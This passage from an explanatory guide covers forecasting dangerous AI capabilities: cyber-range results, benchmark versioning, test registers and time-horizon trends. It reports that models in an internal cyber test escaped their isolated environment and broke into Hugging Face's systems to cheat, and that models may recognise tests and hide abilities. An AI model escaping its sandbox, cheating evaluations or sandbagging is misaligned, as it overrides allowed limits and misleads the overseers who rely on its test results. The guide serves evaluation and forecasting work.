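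Real-world events can be hard to attribute. Engadget mentions an AI-powered hack after which some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days. To decide whether an attack like this happened "without human help", a judge would need to know which model the attackers used and what they did themselves. The victim and the police may never publish those details. Sometimes outsiders have to rely on the developer, as when OpenAI stated that Astra had played no part in the exploitation of the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

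For the head of security, a realistic exercise is probably the best compromise, because it takes place before any harm occurs and a neutral body publishes the result.

### Ladders of precursors

Forecasters can arrange precursors in a ladder, so that each rung gives warning of the next. A ladder for cyberattacks might run from expert-level puzzles to The Last Ones, then to a hardened network such as Zero Energy, and finally to a network whose security team responds to the attack.

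A ladder works only if the dangerous ability requires the precursor and arrives well after it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that nobody can rigorously justify either assumption yet, because there are no good methods for predicting the order in which abilities arise or the gap between them. They accept that some sequences are predictable. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But developers have no track record of such predictions, and may not have enough model generations to build one before a dangerous model arrives.

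The assumption is most secure when the precursor is part of the dangerous task, like the separate steps of The Last Ones. Even there, the warning was weaker than it seems. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, but three of those completed all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6's average of 16. Someone who saw Opus 4.6 get halfway on average could easily have concluded that a full takeover was still several models away.

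A model can also fail on a rung for reasons unrelated to the ability the rung is meant to measure. AISI built a second range, Cooling Tower, to test attacks on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but AISI noted that the model had got stuck in the sections involving ordinary office computers, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts the next month.

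The relevant abilities also don't all improve together. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on Irregular's vulnerability research challenges, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score for evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%. Progress on the lower rungs is therefore weak evidence that models will soon beat an alert security team.

How much a missed warning matters depends on the kind of risk. If the danger is misuse, a developer can still test the finished model thoroughly and decide not to release it. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testing at that stage may be too late for a model that could cause harm on its own, because the danger could begin during training or use inside the company.

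In the cyber case, the order has held so far. The gap of about eight months between AISI's reports of success on The Last Ones and on Zero Energy would be ample warning for a company that needs three months to prepare, but too little for one that needs a year. Instead of assuming the gap is long enough, a forecaster can estimate the probability that, once a model reaches the precursor, some model will reach the dangerous ability within the lead time.

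### How questions fail

On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath to address errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 of the original 350 and removing another 12. Anyone who had already forecast a FrontierMath score then had to decide which version the forecast was about.

The choice matters most for high scores. If 20% of a test's official answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly will score about 80%, and a forecast of 90% cannot come true. To allow for this, a question can state that the maintainers' later corrections apply, or it can use only the problems that a revision leaves unchanged (203 in this case). OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it, so a question about an OpenAI model may need to specify whether those problems count.

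AI Digest's question about persuasion failed even though it had a clear source, threshold and date. It asked whether OpenAI would report a model with a "high" persuasion risk, before safeguards, by the end of 2025. The survey's median forecast was 40%, and Metaculus' *OpenAI flags high AI persuasion risk by 2025* shows a probability of 15%. In April 2025 OpenAI adopted a new framework that left out persuasion, so nobody can say which forecast was better.

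The new framework also redefined the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In May, AI Digest announced that it would resolve that question as ambiguous too, but the final results counted it as a "yes". Whether the forecasters appear to have had any skill depends on this ruling. If the question is excluded, their average Brier score on OpenAI's risk levels improves from 0.26, which is no better than answering 50% every time, to 0.14. The question needed a rule for replaced categories. For example, the judge could use the nearest new category if its threshold is at least as high as the old one, and otherwise void the question.

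The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each one best matched the world. The average expert answered 23% for "rapid". The report at first wrongly presented this as the chance that the world would most closely match that scenario.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows that a predicted share of votes can differ greatly from a probability. In an example adapted from that post, a forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, the forecaster expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and otherwise 20%. The expected share is:

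0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

This is the forecaster's best answer because the institute scores by squared error, which rewards predicting the average. If it scored by absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two shares. Under either rule, the best answer differs from the 23% that readers want to know.

The institute had a good reason for asking about votes, since it can count them in 2030, when people may still disagree about which scenario came true. It corrected the report after the criticism. But titotal suspects that many panelists answered the simpler question about probability, because the text was three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster admitted doing so. The suggested remedy is to ask for the plain probability first, then add questions about the panel's votes that the institute can score.

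A commenter on the post also objected to the range of options. The slowest scenario, "slow", still includes household robots that can load a dishwasher. A panelist who expects less progress has to choose it anyway, and the description may lead others to raise their expectations.

### A worked example from April 2026

The head of security might start by asking when a model will, unaided, compromise AISI's hardest simulated company network. In April 2026, it was already unclear which network this meant. A model had just completed The Last Ones, none had completed Cooling Tower, and AISI planned harder ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. If "hardest" meant the hardest range in existence, the question would have resolved in May, when a model completed Cooling Tower, even though that range still had no defensive tools.

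A better question describes the network by its features, and replaces "when" with a series of dates:

*Will AISI publish, by 31 December 2026, a result in which a general-purpose AI model takes control of a hardened simulated company network without human help? What about by the end of 2027, and of 2028?*

- AISI published no results for this network before May 2026. The network has restricted administrator accounts and endpoint protection (software on each machine that blocks attacks). Its builders did not deliberately plant a way in.
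- The model starts with a connection to the network but no login credentials. It receives a goal and no further guidance.
- "Control" means administrator rights over at least one Windows domain, a group of accounts and machines that a company manages together. AISI must have chosen the domain before the first attempt.
- The model succeeds in at least half of ten or more attempts, each costing no more than $1,000. Attempts that an equipment failure interrupts do not count.
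- AISI may switch the model's safeguards off, and the network need not have anyone responding to the attack.
- If a setup error gives the model a better starting position than AISI intended, the result still counts, provided that the model had no credentials.
- AISI's own report settles the question. A named judge from outside the company rules on anything unclear.
- If AISI tests no model on such a network by a given date, the question for that date is void.

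The question resolved "yes" for the first date. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) appeared on 1 December. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, with one more cut short by an infrastructure problem, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. But small changes to the question would have produced a different answer:

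| Detail of AISI's test | Variant that the result would not have resolved as "yes" |
|---|---|
| The models' safeguards were off | A model does it with its public safeguards on |
| No people or AI systems responded to the attack | A model does it against an active security team |
| A setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start | A model breaks in from outside |
| Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, was off, and the software updates dated from before September 2026 | A model does it on a fully updated network with all standard protections on |
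| The goal was control of the research domain | A model takes over the corporate, management and research parts of the network |
| GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt cost $168 | A model does it at least half the time for under $100 |
| AISI published on 1 December | AISI publishes by 30 November |

The right version depends on the decision. For the head of security, a test with safeguards off is appropriate, because attackers can download open-weight models and remove their safeguards. Help Net Security quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who says open-weight models are four to six months behind the leading ones, so models comparable to Astra will probably be openly available during 2027. Counted from AISI's announcement, that lag gives a date between April and June 2027. A year-long programme that started in April 2026 would finish at about that time, while one that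 started after the announcement would finish at least six months later.

AISI's test had no defenders, and Haigh warned that the result doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team. A company whose staff watch its network day and night should therefore ask a second question about defended networks. The test is closer to the situation of a company without such staff.

A forecaster could have foreseen that something in a complex test might go wrong and added a general rule for it, even though nobody could have predicted the particular setup error. A faulty router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The rule above counts the result because attackers often get inside a real network by other means, such as tricking an employee. A company worried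 mainly about its internet-facing systems would want the opposite rule. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version of Zero Energy, which would allow a separate question for each.

The question also needs to list the features that make a target "hardened". Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", while AISI found that the same model broke into a hardened network in every completed run. Both can be right if they define the word differently. Mathur's press report calls Zero Energy a simulation of a "small, weakly defended company network", which is how AISI described The Last Ones. A judge who relied on that report might have ruled that Zero Energy did not qualify as hardened.

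The rule for voiding the question keeps the model's ability separate from AISI's schedule. Zero Energy took five months to build, and in April nobody outside AISI could be sure that a hardened range would be ready that year. Suppose the forecaster thought there was a 70% chance that AISI would test a model on a hardened range by December, and a 50% chance that a model would succeed if tested. Without the rule, the forecast would be 35%, and the question could resolve "no" just because the range was late. With the rule, the forecast is 50%, and the question resolves "no" only if AISI tests models and none of them meets the standard.

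## Assembling the record of dangerous-capability tests

After writing the question, the forecaster needs a record of which models have been tested on the task or a similar one, when, under what conditions, and how well they did. For most dangerous capabilities, nobody publishes such a record. Testers have released many results, but in different places and formats, and deciding which results are comparable can take more judgement than fitting a trend line to them.

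### Where results appear and why they do not form a series

Developers report most of their dangerous-capability tests in system cards. AISI tests many of the same models and publishes some of the results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) publishes evaluations of individual models, and METR maintains a series of time-horizon estimates. Universities, companies and non-profits contribute benchmarks, such as Cybench for hacking and the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure.

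Scores on the same test may not be comparable if the question format differs. OpenAI's April 2025 system card reported that o3 scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the same as its predecessor, o1, so a forecaster who had only the card would have seen no progress. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer from several. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must pick every correct answer. When SecureBio ran both models in that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) suggest in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that scores in the easier format may have reached their ceiling.

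The software used to run a test can change a model's score by about 15 points. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) notes that published MMLU scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B include both 63.7 and 48.8, because the testers used different evaluation programs.

Other series stop because models reach the test's maximum score. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that the best Cybench score more than doubled during 2025, and that Anthropic's Mythos then became the first model to complete every task. No later model can score higher, so testers have little reason to keep running Cybench, and the series ends just as models' cyber abilities become worrying.

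Some of the record consists of verdicts, such as a statement that a model is below a risk tier. These are hard to convert into data because developers change the tiers. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes in developers' safety frameworks, reproduces the changelog of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic revised its tiers in all four risk categories in March 2026. In June it changed the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons, and in July it changed the automated research threshold again. A verdict of "below the threshold" could therefore describe a different level of ability in August than in February. Readers could not easily check this, because the earlier versions were no longer on the hosting site when the study's data were collected.

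### How complete the published reports are

In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting benchmarks of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, the construction of the test, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, the model's performance, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation of the results. One criterion is that developers predict how models will perform in the near future, which would give forecasters something to score. The standard covers only the reporting, so a badly designed test could meet every criterion.

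Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three system cards from spring 2025, for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Eight of the 23 were fully met by at least one card for some test, eight more were partly met, and the remaining seven were not met by any card. None of the cards included an example question, a full account of how the testers had prompted and equipped the model, or a description of what result would have disproved the developer's conclusion.

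Individual tests scored lower than that combined figure. The best-reported test in the o3 card met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best in the Gemini card met five of 19. Sometimes the main finding was unclear because one number was missing. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three.

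These cards were among the most detailed of their time, so the typical card was probably worse. They also predate STREAM, and developers may have improved their cards since.

A much larger audit suggests that the problem persisted into 2026, though it covers AI benchmarks in general. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, and 95.6% lacked the limit on the length of the model's output. Where a developer and an outsider had both tested the same model on the same benchmark, the outsiders supplied about 17% of the basic settings and the developers none. Some of these gaps may come from how the database was compiled, since a developer can describe a setting in a document that the compilers did not use.

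Independent checks were also rare, as only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. In 94 of the 181 groups of results where several organisations had used the same measure, the results differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold. A forecaster who finds a single published score should therefore allow for more error than any margin the testers report.

### Costa's audit of the forecasting record

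In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) tried to forecast capability milestones from public data, but the data did not support the forecasts, and the paper documents why. Using an evidence cutoff of 12 August 2026, Costa assembled a record of 62 AI systems (27 closed and 35 with openly available weights), 12 benchmark versions, and 144 dated events such as releases, results and corrections.

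A forecaster who wants to predict time horizons from training compute needs systems for which both figures are public. Costa found seven such systems. The sample had METR horizons for 26 systems, all closed, and compute estimates for all 35 open systems but only eight closed ones. The other 19 closed systems, including every closed model from 2026, had no compute estimate. The seven systems are therefore mostly older, and a curve fitted to them describes an earlier frontier. Filling the gaps with averages would not help, because developers choose what to disclose and newer closed models are the most likely to lack estimates.

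Costa also found that 52 of the 71 substantive measurements (73.2%) came from METR's current time-horizon programme. These share tasks and methods, so a flaw in METR's tasks could affect all 52. The percentage probably exaggerates the imbalance. Fifty-two is exactly twice 26, which suggests that Costa counted each system's horizons at 50% and 80% success separately. Counting each system once would lower METR's share to 26 of 45, or 58%.

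The audit has one author and uses only public data. Costa chose many of the systems because they had the records that the original analysis needed, and lists four models that the sample leaves out. The percentages may therefore not hold across all AI models. Developers have their own figures for training computation, so they may be able to make forecasts that outsiders cannot.

### Testing whether two versions share a scale

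Even a single programme changes its instrument. METR replaced version 1.0 of its time-horizon test with version 1.1, and a forecaster with results from both has to decide whether to put them on one chart. Costa tested this with the seven systems that METR had measured on both, by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons:

log₂(new horizon) = α + β × log₂(old horizon)

If β is 1, the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor, and the forecaster can correct for the change by dividing by that factor. Costa's estimate was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, a model with twice another's horizon on the old version has about 2.3 times the other's horizon on the new one. Horizons that doubled every seven months on the old version would double every 5.8 months on the new one, with no change in the models.

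The evidence for this is fairly weak. The interval only just excludes 1 and is consistent with doubling times from about 5.0 to 6.9 months. Leaving out one system at a time gave slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. The method also treats the old horizons as exact, although they have wide margins of error. Random error in them usually makes the fitted slope too shallow, so the true difference between the versions could be larger.

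Costa ran the same test on six systems with scores on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, and the result depended on the scale used for the scores. The slope was 1.312 with percentages but 0.976, close to a constant shift, with the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. MMLU-Pro changes the questions and the number of answer options, so even a slope of 1 would not prove that the two tests measure the same thing.

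With so few systems, either comparison could reliably detect a slope's difference from 1 only if it was about 25% or more. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% difference would take 31 systems for METR's test and 23 for MMLU, if the scores were as noisy and spread out as those observed. Choosing models that span the whole range of scores could reduce the number of systems needed.

From all this Costa derives a list of what a dated forecast should report at a minimum:

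- What exactly the forecast is about, and for which population of systems or tasks.
- The benchmark and its version, any changes to its questions, and the formula linking one version to the next.
- The exact model, its tools and surrounding software, whoever or whatever graded it, and the computing budget it had.
- How many systems have data on both the predictor and the outcome, and what the forecaster assumed about the rest.
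- Where the measurements came from, how far the sources depend on each other, and whether anyone has replicated them.
- A plan, fixed in advance, for testing the method on past data and scoring it.

Few of the forecasts described so far would pass. Costa concludes only that forecasters should show where the data stop and their assumptions begin, not that they should wait for better data. A forecast based on release dates, for example, needs no compute estimates.

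### How the budget changes a score

Testers usually set the computing budget on Costa's list as a limit on tokens, including those a model spends on reasoning. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of raising this limit. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, attempted each task five times under each of two feedback conditions. The models could summarise their earlier work when it grew too long and submit new answers after a wrong one.

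| Benchmark | Typical limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
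| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two most responsive benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. But no single correction would work for every test, because a large increase made almost no difference on HealthBench, while a tenfold increase added nearly 12 points on FrontierMath.

The upper limit of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks is unknown. All ten models that AISI tested on 71 hacking puzzles were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Of the two that had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably could not get further, while Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

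The budget also affects the slope of a trend. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks more reliably. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most later ones kept improving. If testers keep the same small budget for years, they may increasingly underestimate new models and make progress look slower than it is. If they raise the budget with each generation, some of the apparent progress will come from the larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of score against tokens and comparing generations over the same token range.

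Feedback also affects scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models resubmit added 25 points when the tester told them whether each answer was right, and nine points without that feedback. A forecaster has to judge which condition resembles the threat. Someone attacking a computer usually finds out whether an exploit worked, but someone designing a pathogen may not know for weeks.

How much a model can do with a given number of tokens also depends on the software around it, known as scaffolding. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes two weeks of work by testers to improve one model's scaffolding. The improved version matched a 25% success rate on cyber tasks with about 13% of the tokens. A register that recorded the token budget but not the scaffolding would miss this difference.

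### The nearest things to systematic tracking

AISI's Trends Report is probably the closest thing to a public time series of dangerous capabilities. AISI ran its own private tests on models released between 2022 and October 2025, usually ten times per task. The best models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in late 2023 to 50%. On software tasks that take a person at least an hour, it rose from under 5% to over 40% by mid-2025. On 11 simplified versions of tasks a model would need to complete to copy itself to other computers, the best score rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in the summer of 2025.

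Outsiders can do little with these series beyond reading the charts. AISI does not name the models, so they cannot match its scores to training computation, price or results on other tests. The lines show the best score so far, so a new model that did worse does not appear, and a flat stretch could mean that ten models failed to beat the best score or that none were tested. AISI also plots each model at its original release date, even where it tested a later version of a model from before 2025. This makes some early models look better than they were and progress look slower. AISI withholds the methods of its most hazardous tests and warns readers not to treat the report as a forecast.

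The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since reported that the openly available models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro match the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is a good template for a single entry in the record. According to Costa, it used fixed scaffolding, controlled token budgets and unpublished tasks, and it measured cost.

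Batzner and colleagues have built a shared format for storing test results and a public database that held more than 200,000 results in May 2026. Each record lists who ran the test, how they accessed the model, what settings they used and what the score means, and marks any settings that are unknown. Nobody can alter an accepted record, so errors are handled by a visible correction or retraction. A register of dangerous-capability tests could extend this format rather than use a new one.

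### The fields of an entry

The table below lists the fields and fills them in for OpenAI's result on the Virology Capabilities Test, using details from Reed and colleagues.

| Field | What to record | Entry for o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer, exact version, release date, open or closed weights | OpenAI o3, closed; system card of 16 April 2025 |
| Harm | The harmful outcome and the obstacle that the skill would remove | Biological misuse; fixing laboratory procedures that fail |
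| Test | Name and version | Virology Capabilities Test, early variant with a slightly different set of questions |
| Tester | Developer, government body or independent group | OpenAI, the developer |
| Format | Type of task and method of scoring | Multiple choice, one answer to select |
| Conditions | Tools, scaffolding, safeguards, token limit, attempts, feedback | Full details not reported |
| Result | Score and margin of error, at several budgets if possible | 59%; no confidence interval reported |
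| Comparison | Human experts and earlier models under the same conditions | o1 scored 59%; OpenAI also gave a human score |
| Advance commitment | The result that would have changed the tester's conclusion | Not reported |
| Status | Scored, failed, invalid, withheld or untested | Scored |
| Linked entries | The same model on other versions or formats | SecureBio's run with all correct answers required: o3 44%, o1 35% |

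The linked entry makes this result useful to a forecaster. It shows a nine-point gain where the original format showed none, and it includes a warning against putting the 59% and the 44% on the same line.

The harm field follows *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank CSIS arguing that a test should specify who would cause the harm and what they already have. The same laboratory advice may help a trained biologist with a laboratory much more than a novice without one. Facts about the model, such as a range for its training computation, belong in a separate table with one row per version, so that revising an estimate there updates the record of every test of that version.

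### Old models, failures and gaps

Whenever a test changes, its maintainers should run a fixed panel of older models on both the old and new versions. Without these overlapping results, nobody can do even the rough check that Costa did. Given Costa's calculation, a reasonable panel would have about 30 models from several developers, with scores ranging from poor to excellent.

Most models in the panel should have open weights, because developers withdraw closed models. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates the length of tasks that models can complete without writing out their reasoning, covers 14 models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were no longer available, so it used two similar models instead. But open models trail the frontier by several months, so the panel also needs the best current closed models, tested before developers withdraw them.

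The register should list every model that meets a stated rule, such as each new flagship from a named set of developers, whether or not anyone has tested it. Otherwise the record will favour successes, which testers are keener to announce. For example, a list of four models that have broken into a certain kind of network doesn't show whether the ability is common at the frontier (four of five models tested) or still unusual (four of 20).

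The record should list each failure with the budget used and any partial progress, because a model that failed within ten million tokens might still succeed with 100 million. It should leave entries for untested models blank rather than count them as failures. It should mark a result "withheld" when the result exists but is not public, which is informative if the developer used to publish that score.

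"Invalid" covers attempts in which the equipment broke, safeguards blocked the task or the model cheated. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cyber test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. A score that understates a model's ability is harder to spot. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a low score may conceal an ability. Testers should record any sign of this next to the score.

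### Cost, secrecy and misuse

The panel's cost depends mostly on the test. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt on AISI's hardened network cost $168. At that price, ten attempts by each of 30 models would cost about $50,000, a small sum for a government institute. But a set of 71 hacking puzzles, with five attempts at each and a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, could use up to 17.75 billion tokens per model. At an illustrative $1 per million tokens, that is nearly $18,000 per model and over $500,000 for the panel. Maintainers can reduce this cost by running a sample of tasks that covers the full range of difficulty, but they can't do the same for experiments with people. Repeating a laboratory trial with 153 novices for every old model is not feasible, so the register's uplift section will remain a list of separate studies.

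Developers may object that training computation and testing methods are trade secrets. Forecasters often need only a range for the computation, and outside auditors could confirm it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that third parties verify developers' safety claims using secure access to non-public information. Unless a law required these audits, they would depend on developers' cooperation, and a company has less reason to volunteer the more it has to hide. Forecasters should therefore expect many blanks in the register for the most advanced closed models.

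The risk of misuse is a better reason to keep some details private. Test questions about pathogens, working exploits and the prompts that got a model to comply could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave such details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a national AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. A register could similarly make the score, date, budget and status public and limit access to the tasks and transcripts to approved researchers.

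Restricting access does not remove all the risk. Attackers could still use the public part to find out which open model performs best at a given price, so for open models it may be wise to delay the entry or publish only a range of scores. The private part would be a valuable target for thieves, and since the Hugging Face break-in its keepers have to treat the models under test as potential thieves too. It should therefore be stored on systems that no model under test can reach, and different institutions should hold the material for different hazards.

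A forecaster can still start with a spreadsheet. The head of security in the earlier example needs perhaps 20 rows, covering the main models since 2024 and a few cyber tests, and can fill most of them from public reports in a few days. The remaining blanks will show how much of the forecast has to come from judgement.

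## Extrapolating a measured trend

The simplest way to turn the record into a forecast is to extend its trend line, the rule that individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat. A trend forecast takes five steps:

1. Choose a measure on which several models have results from the same version of the test, with room left below the maximum score.
2. Transform the scores so that steady progress looks like a straight line. Logarithms suit quantities with no upper limit, such as a time horizon, and the logit (explained below) suits percentages.
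3. Fit a line to the models that set a new record, by release date. Its slope is the rate of progress.
4. Extend the line to the target date and reverse the transformation.
5. Widen the range for error in the starting point and the rate, and for the chance that the rate will change.

The arithmetic is easy. Forecasters who use the same data usually disagree because they fitted different periods.

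### Percentages and the logit scale

The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 40.7% during 2025. Adding the same 38.7 points again gives 79% at the end of 2026 and an impossible 118% a year later. The logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, avoids this:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit is zero at 50% and has no upper or lower limit. To turn a logit x back into a percentage, the forecaster calculates 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which always lies between 0 and 100%.

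The logit also fits a common model of testing, in which an AI's chance of solving a task depends on the gap between its ability and the task's difficulty. If ability rises steadily, the logit of the success rate on tasks of equal difficulty rises in a straight line. Real tests mix easy and hard tasks, so the line is only roughly straight.

A forecaster could start 2025 from the best score before o3 or the one after it, both of which Epoch AI lists:

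| Score at the start | Its logit | Logit of 40.7% | Gain in 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (before o3) | −3.89 | −0.38 | 3.52 | 96% |
| 24% (after o3) | −1.15 | −0.38 | 0.78 | 60% |

Moving the starting point by a few weeks changes the forecast by 36 percentage points. Extrapolating the first line means assuming that a jump like o3's happens every year, while extrapolating the second means assuming that it won't happen again. A forecaster with no view on whether such jumps will recur could take the midpoint of the two logits, which gives 85%, and use 60% and 96% as a rough range.

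The best score had reached 94% by September 2026, according to Todd. The steeper line gives about 89% for the middle of that month, so even the higher forecast was slightly too low.

But the 94% is hard to compare with the earlier scores, because it probably comes from the corrected version of the test that Epoch AI released in June. If a fifth of the old answers were wrong, the earlier scores of 2% and 40.7% were really 2.5% and 51% of the solvable problems. Repeating the logit gain would then give 98% of the solvable problems, which is a score of 98% on the new version but 78% on the old one. Only running the older models on the corrected problems would show how much of the rise in 2026 came from the correction.

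Two adjustments help with dangerous-capability tests. The logit of 0% or 100% is infinite, so a forecaster with k successes in n attempts can use ln((k + ½) / (n − k + ½)) instead. For a model that failed all ten attempts, this gives −3.0. On multiple-choice tests, a model that guesses will get a share g of the questions right. If the model's score is p, the forecaster can correct for guessing by using ln((p − g) / (1 − p)).

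### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR begins by paying people to do its tasks. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average, and a task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. The model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check for runs in which it cheated, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR then fits a curve that relates success to length:

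logit(chance of success) = β × log₂(H / t)

Here t is the length of the task, H is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the logit is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's time horizon as 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. From 27 to 289 minutes is 3.4 doublings, over which the logit of the success rate falls by 1.39, so β is about 0.41. Each doubling of a task's length therefore cut the model's odds of success by a third. On tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, it would have succeeded about 40% of the time.

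Both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so the 80% figure is not a separate measurement. Doing better on the hardest tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon, as one of the method's main authors points out in a January 2026 note on its limitations (METR, 2026).

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that nobody has figures for 95% or 99%. METR accepts that it cannot supply them. It estimated in its January note that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. This gap is serious for a company that wants to leave work to an AI agent. It matters less for attacks that someone can easily repeat, since four independent attempts with a 50% chance each give a 94% chance of at least one success.

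### Choosing the period to fit

METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. In January 2026 it introduced version 1.1 of the test, which has 228 tasks instead of 170. METR (2026) gives three doubling times for the new version, depending on where the line begins. The last column shows the result of applying each one to Claude Opus 4.5, which came out on 24 November 2025 and had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new version.

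| Models fitted | Doubling time | Horizon on 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 22 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (95% interval 107–161) | 45 hours (30–72) |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 124 hours |

The statistical error in the middle row is smaller than the difference between the rows. A short period captures a recent change of pace, but it contains fewer models, so one unusual result can change the slope. The slope also depends on the tasks. On the new version of the tasks, METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line steeper.

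The starting point is also uncertain, because METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. To combine this with the error in the rate, a forecaster can express both errors in doublings and take the square root of the sum of their squares. In the middle row, the upper errors are 0.7 doublings for the rate and 1.2 for the start, which combine to about 1.4. The lower errors of 0.6 and 0.9 combine to about 1.1. The range widens from 30–72 hours to roughly 21–116 hours. The result is approximate because the two errors come from the same tasks and so are not independent.

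The forecaster has to judge separately how likely the trend is to change, because no formula gives that probability. They can give each row a weight, such as 25%, 50% and 25%, and add a slower case if chips or money might run short.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts a forecast of this kind that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made on 14 January 2026. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, and horizons had doubled slightly less than twice a year since 2019. The trend therefore implied somewhat less than 20 hours, or two doublings, by the end of the year. Because the recent pace might have been faster, Cotra set her median higher, at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

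This was a sensible reading of the data she had. On the old version of METR's test, horizons had doubled every 165 days since 2023. At that rate, a five-hour horizon would grow to 23 hours in a year. Two weeks after her forecast, the doubling time fell to 131 days on the new version of the test, a rate at which five hours would grow to 35.

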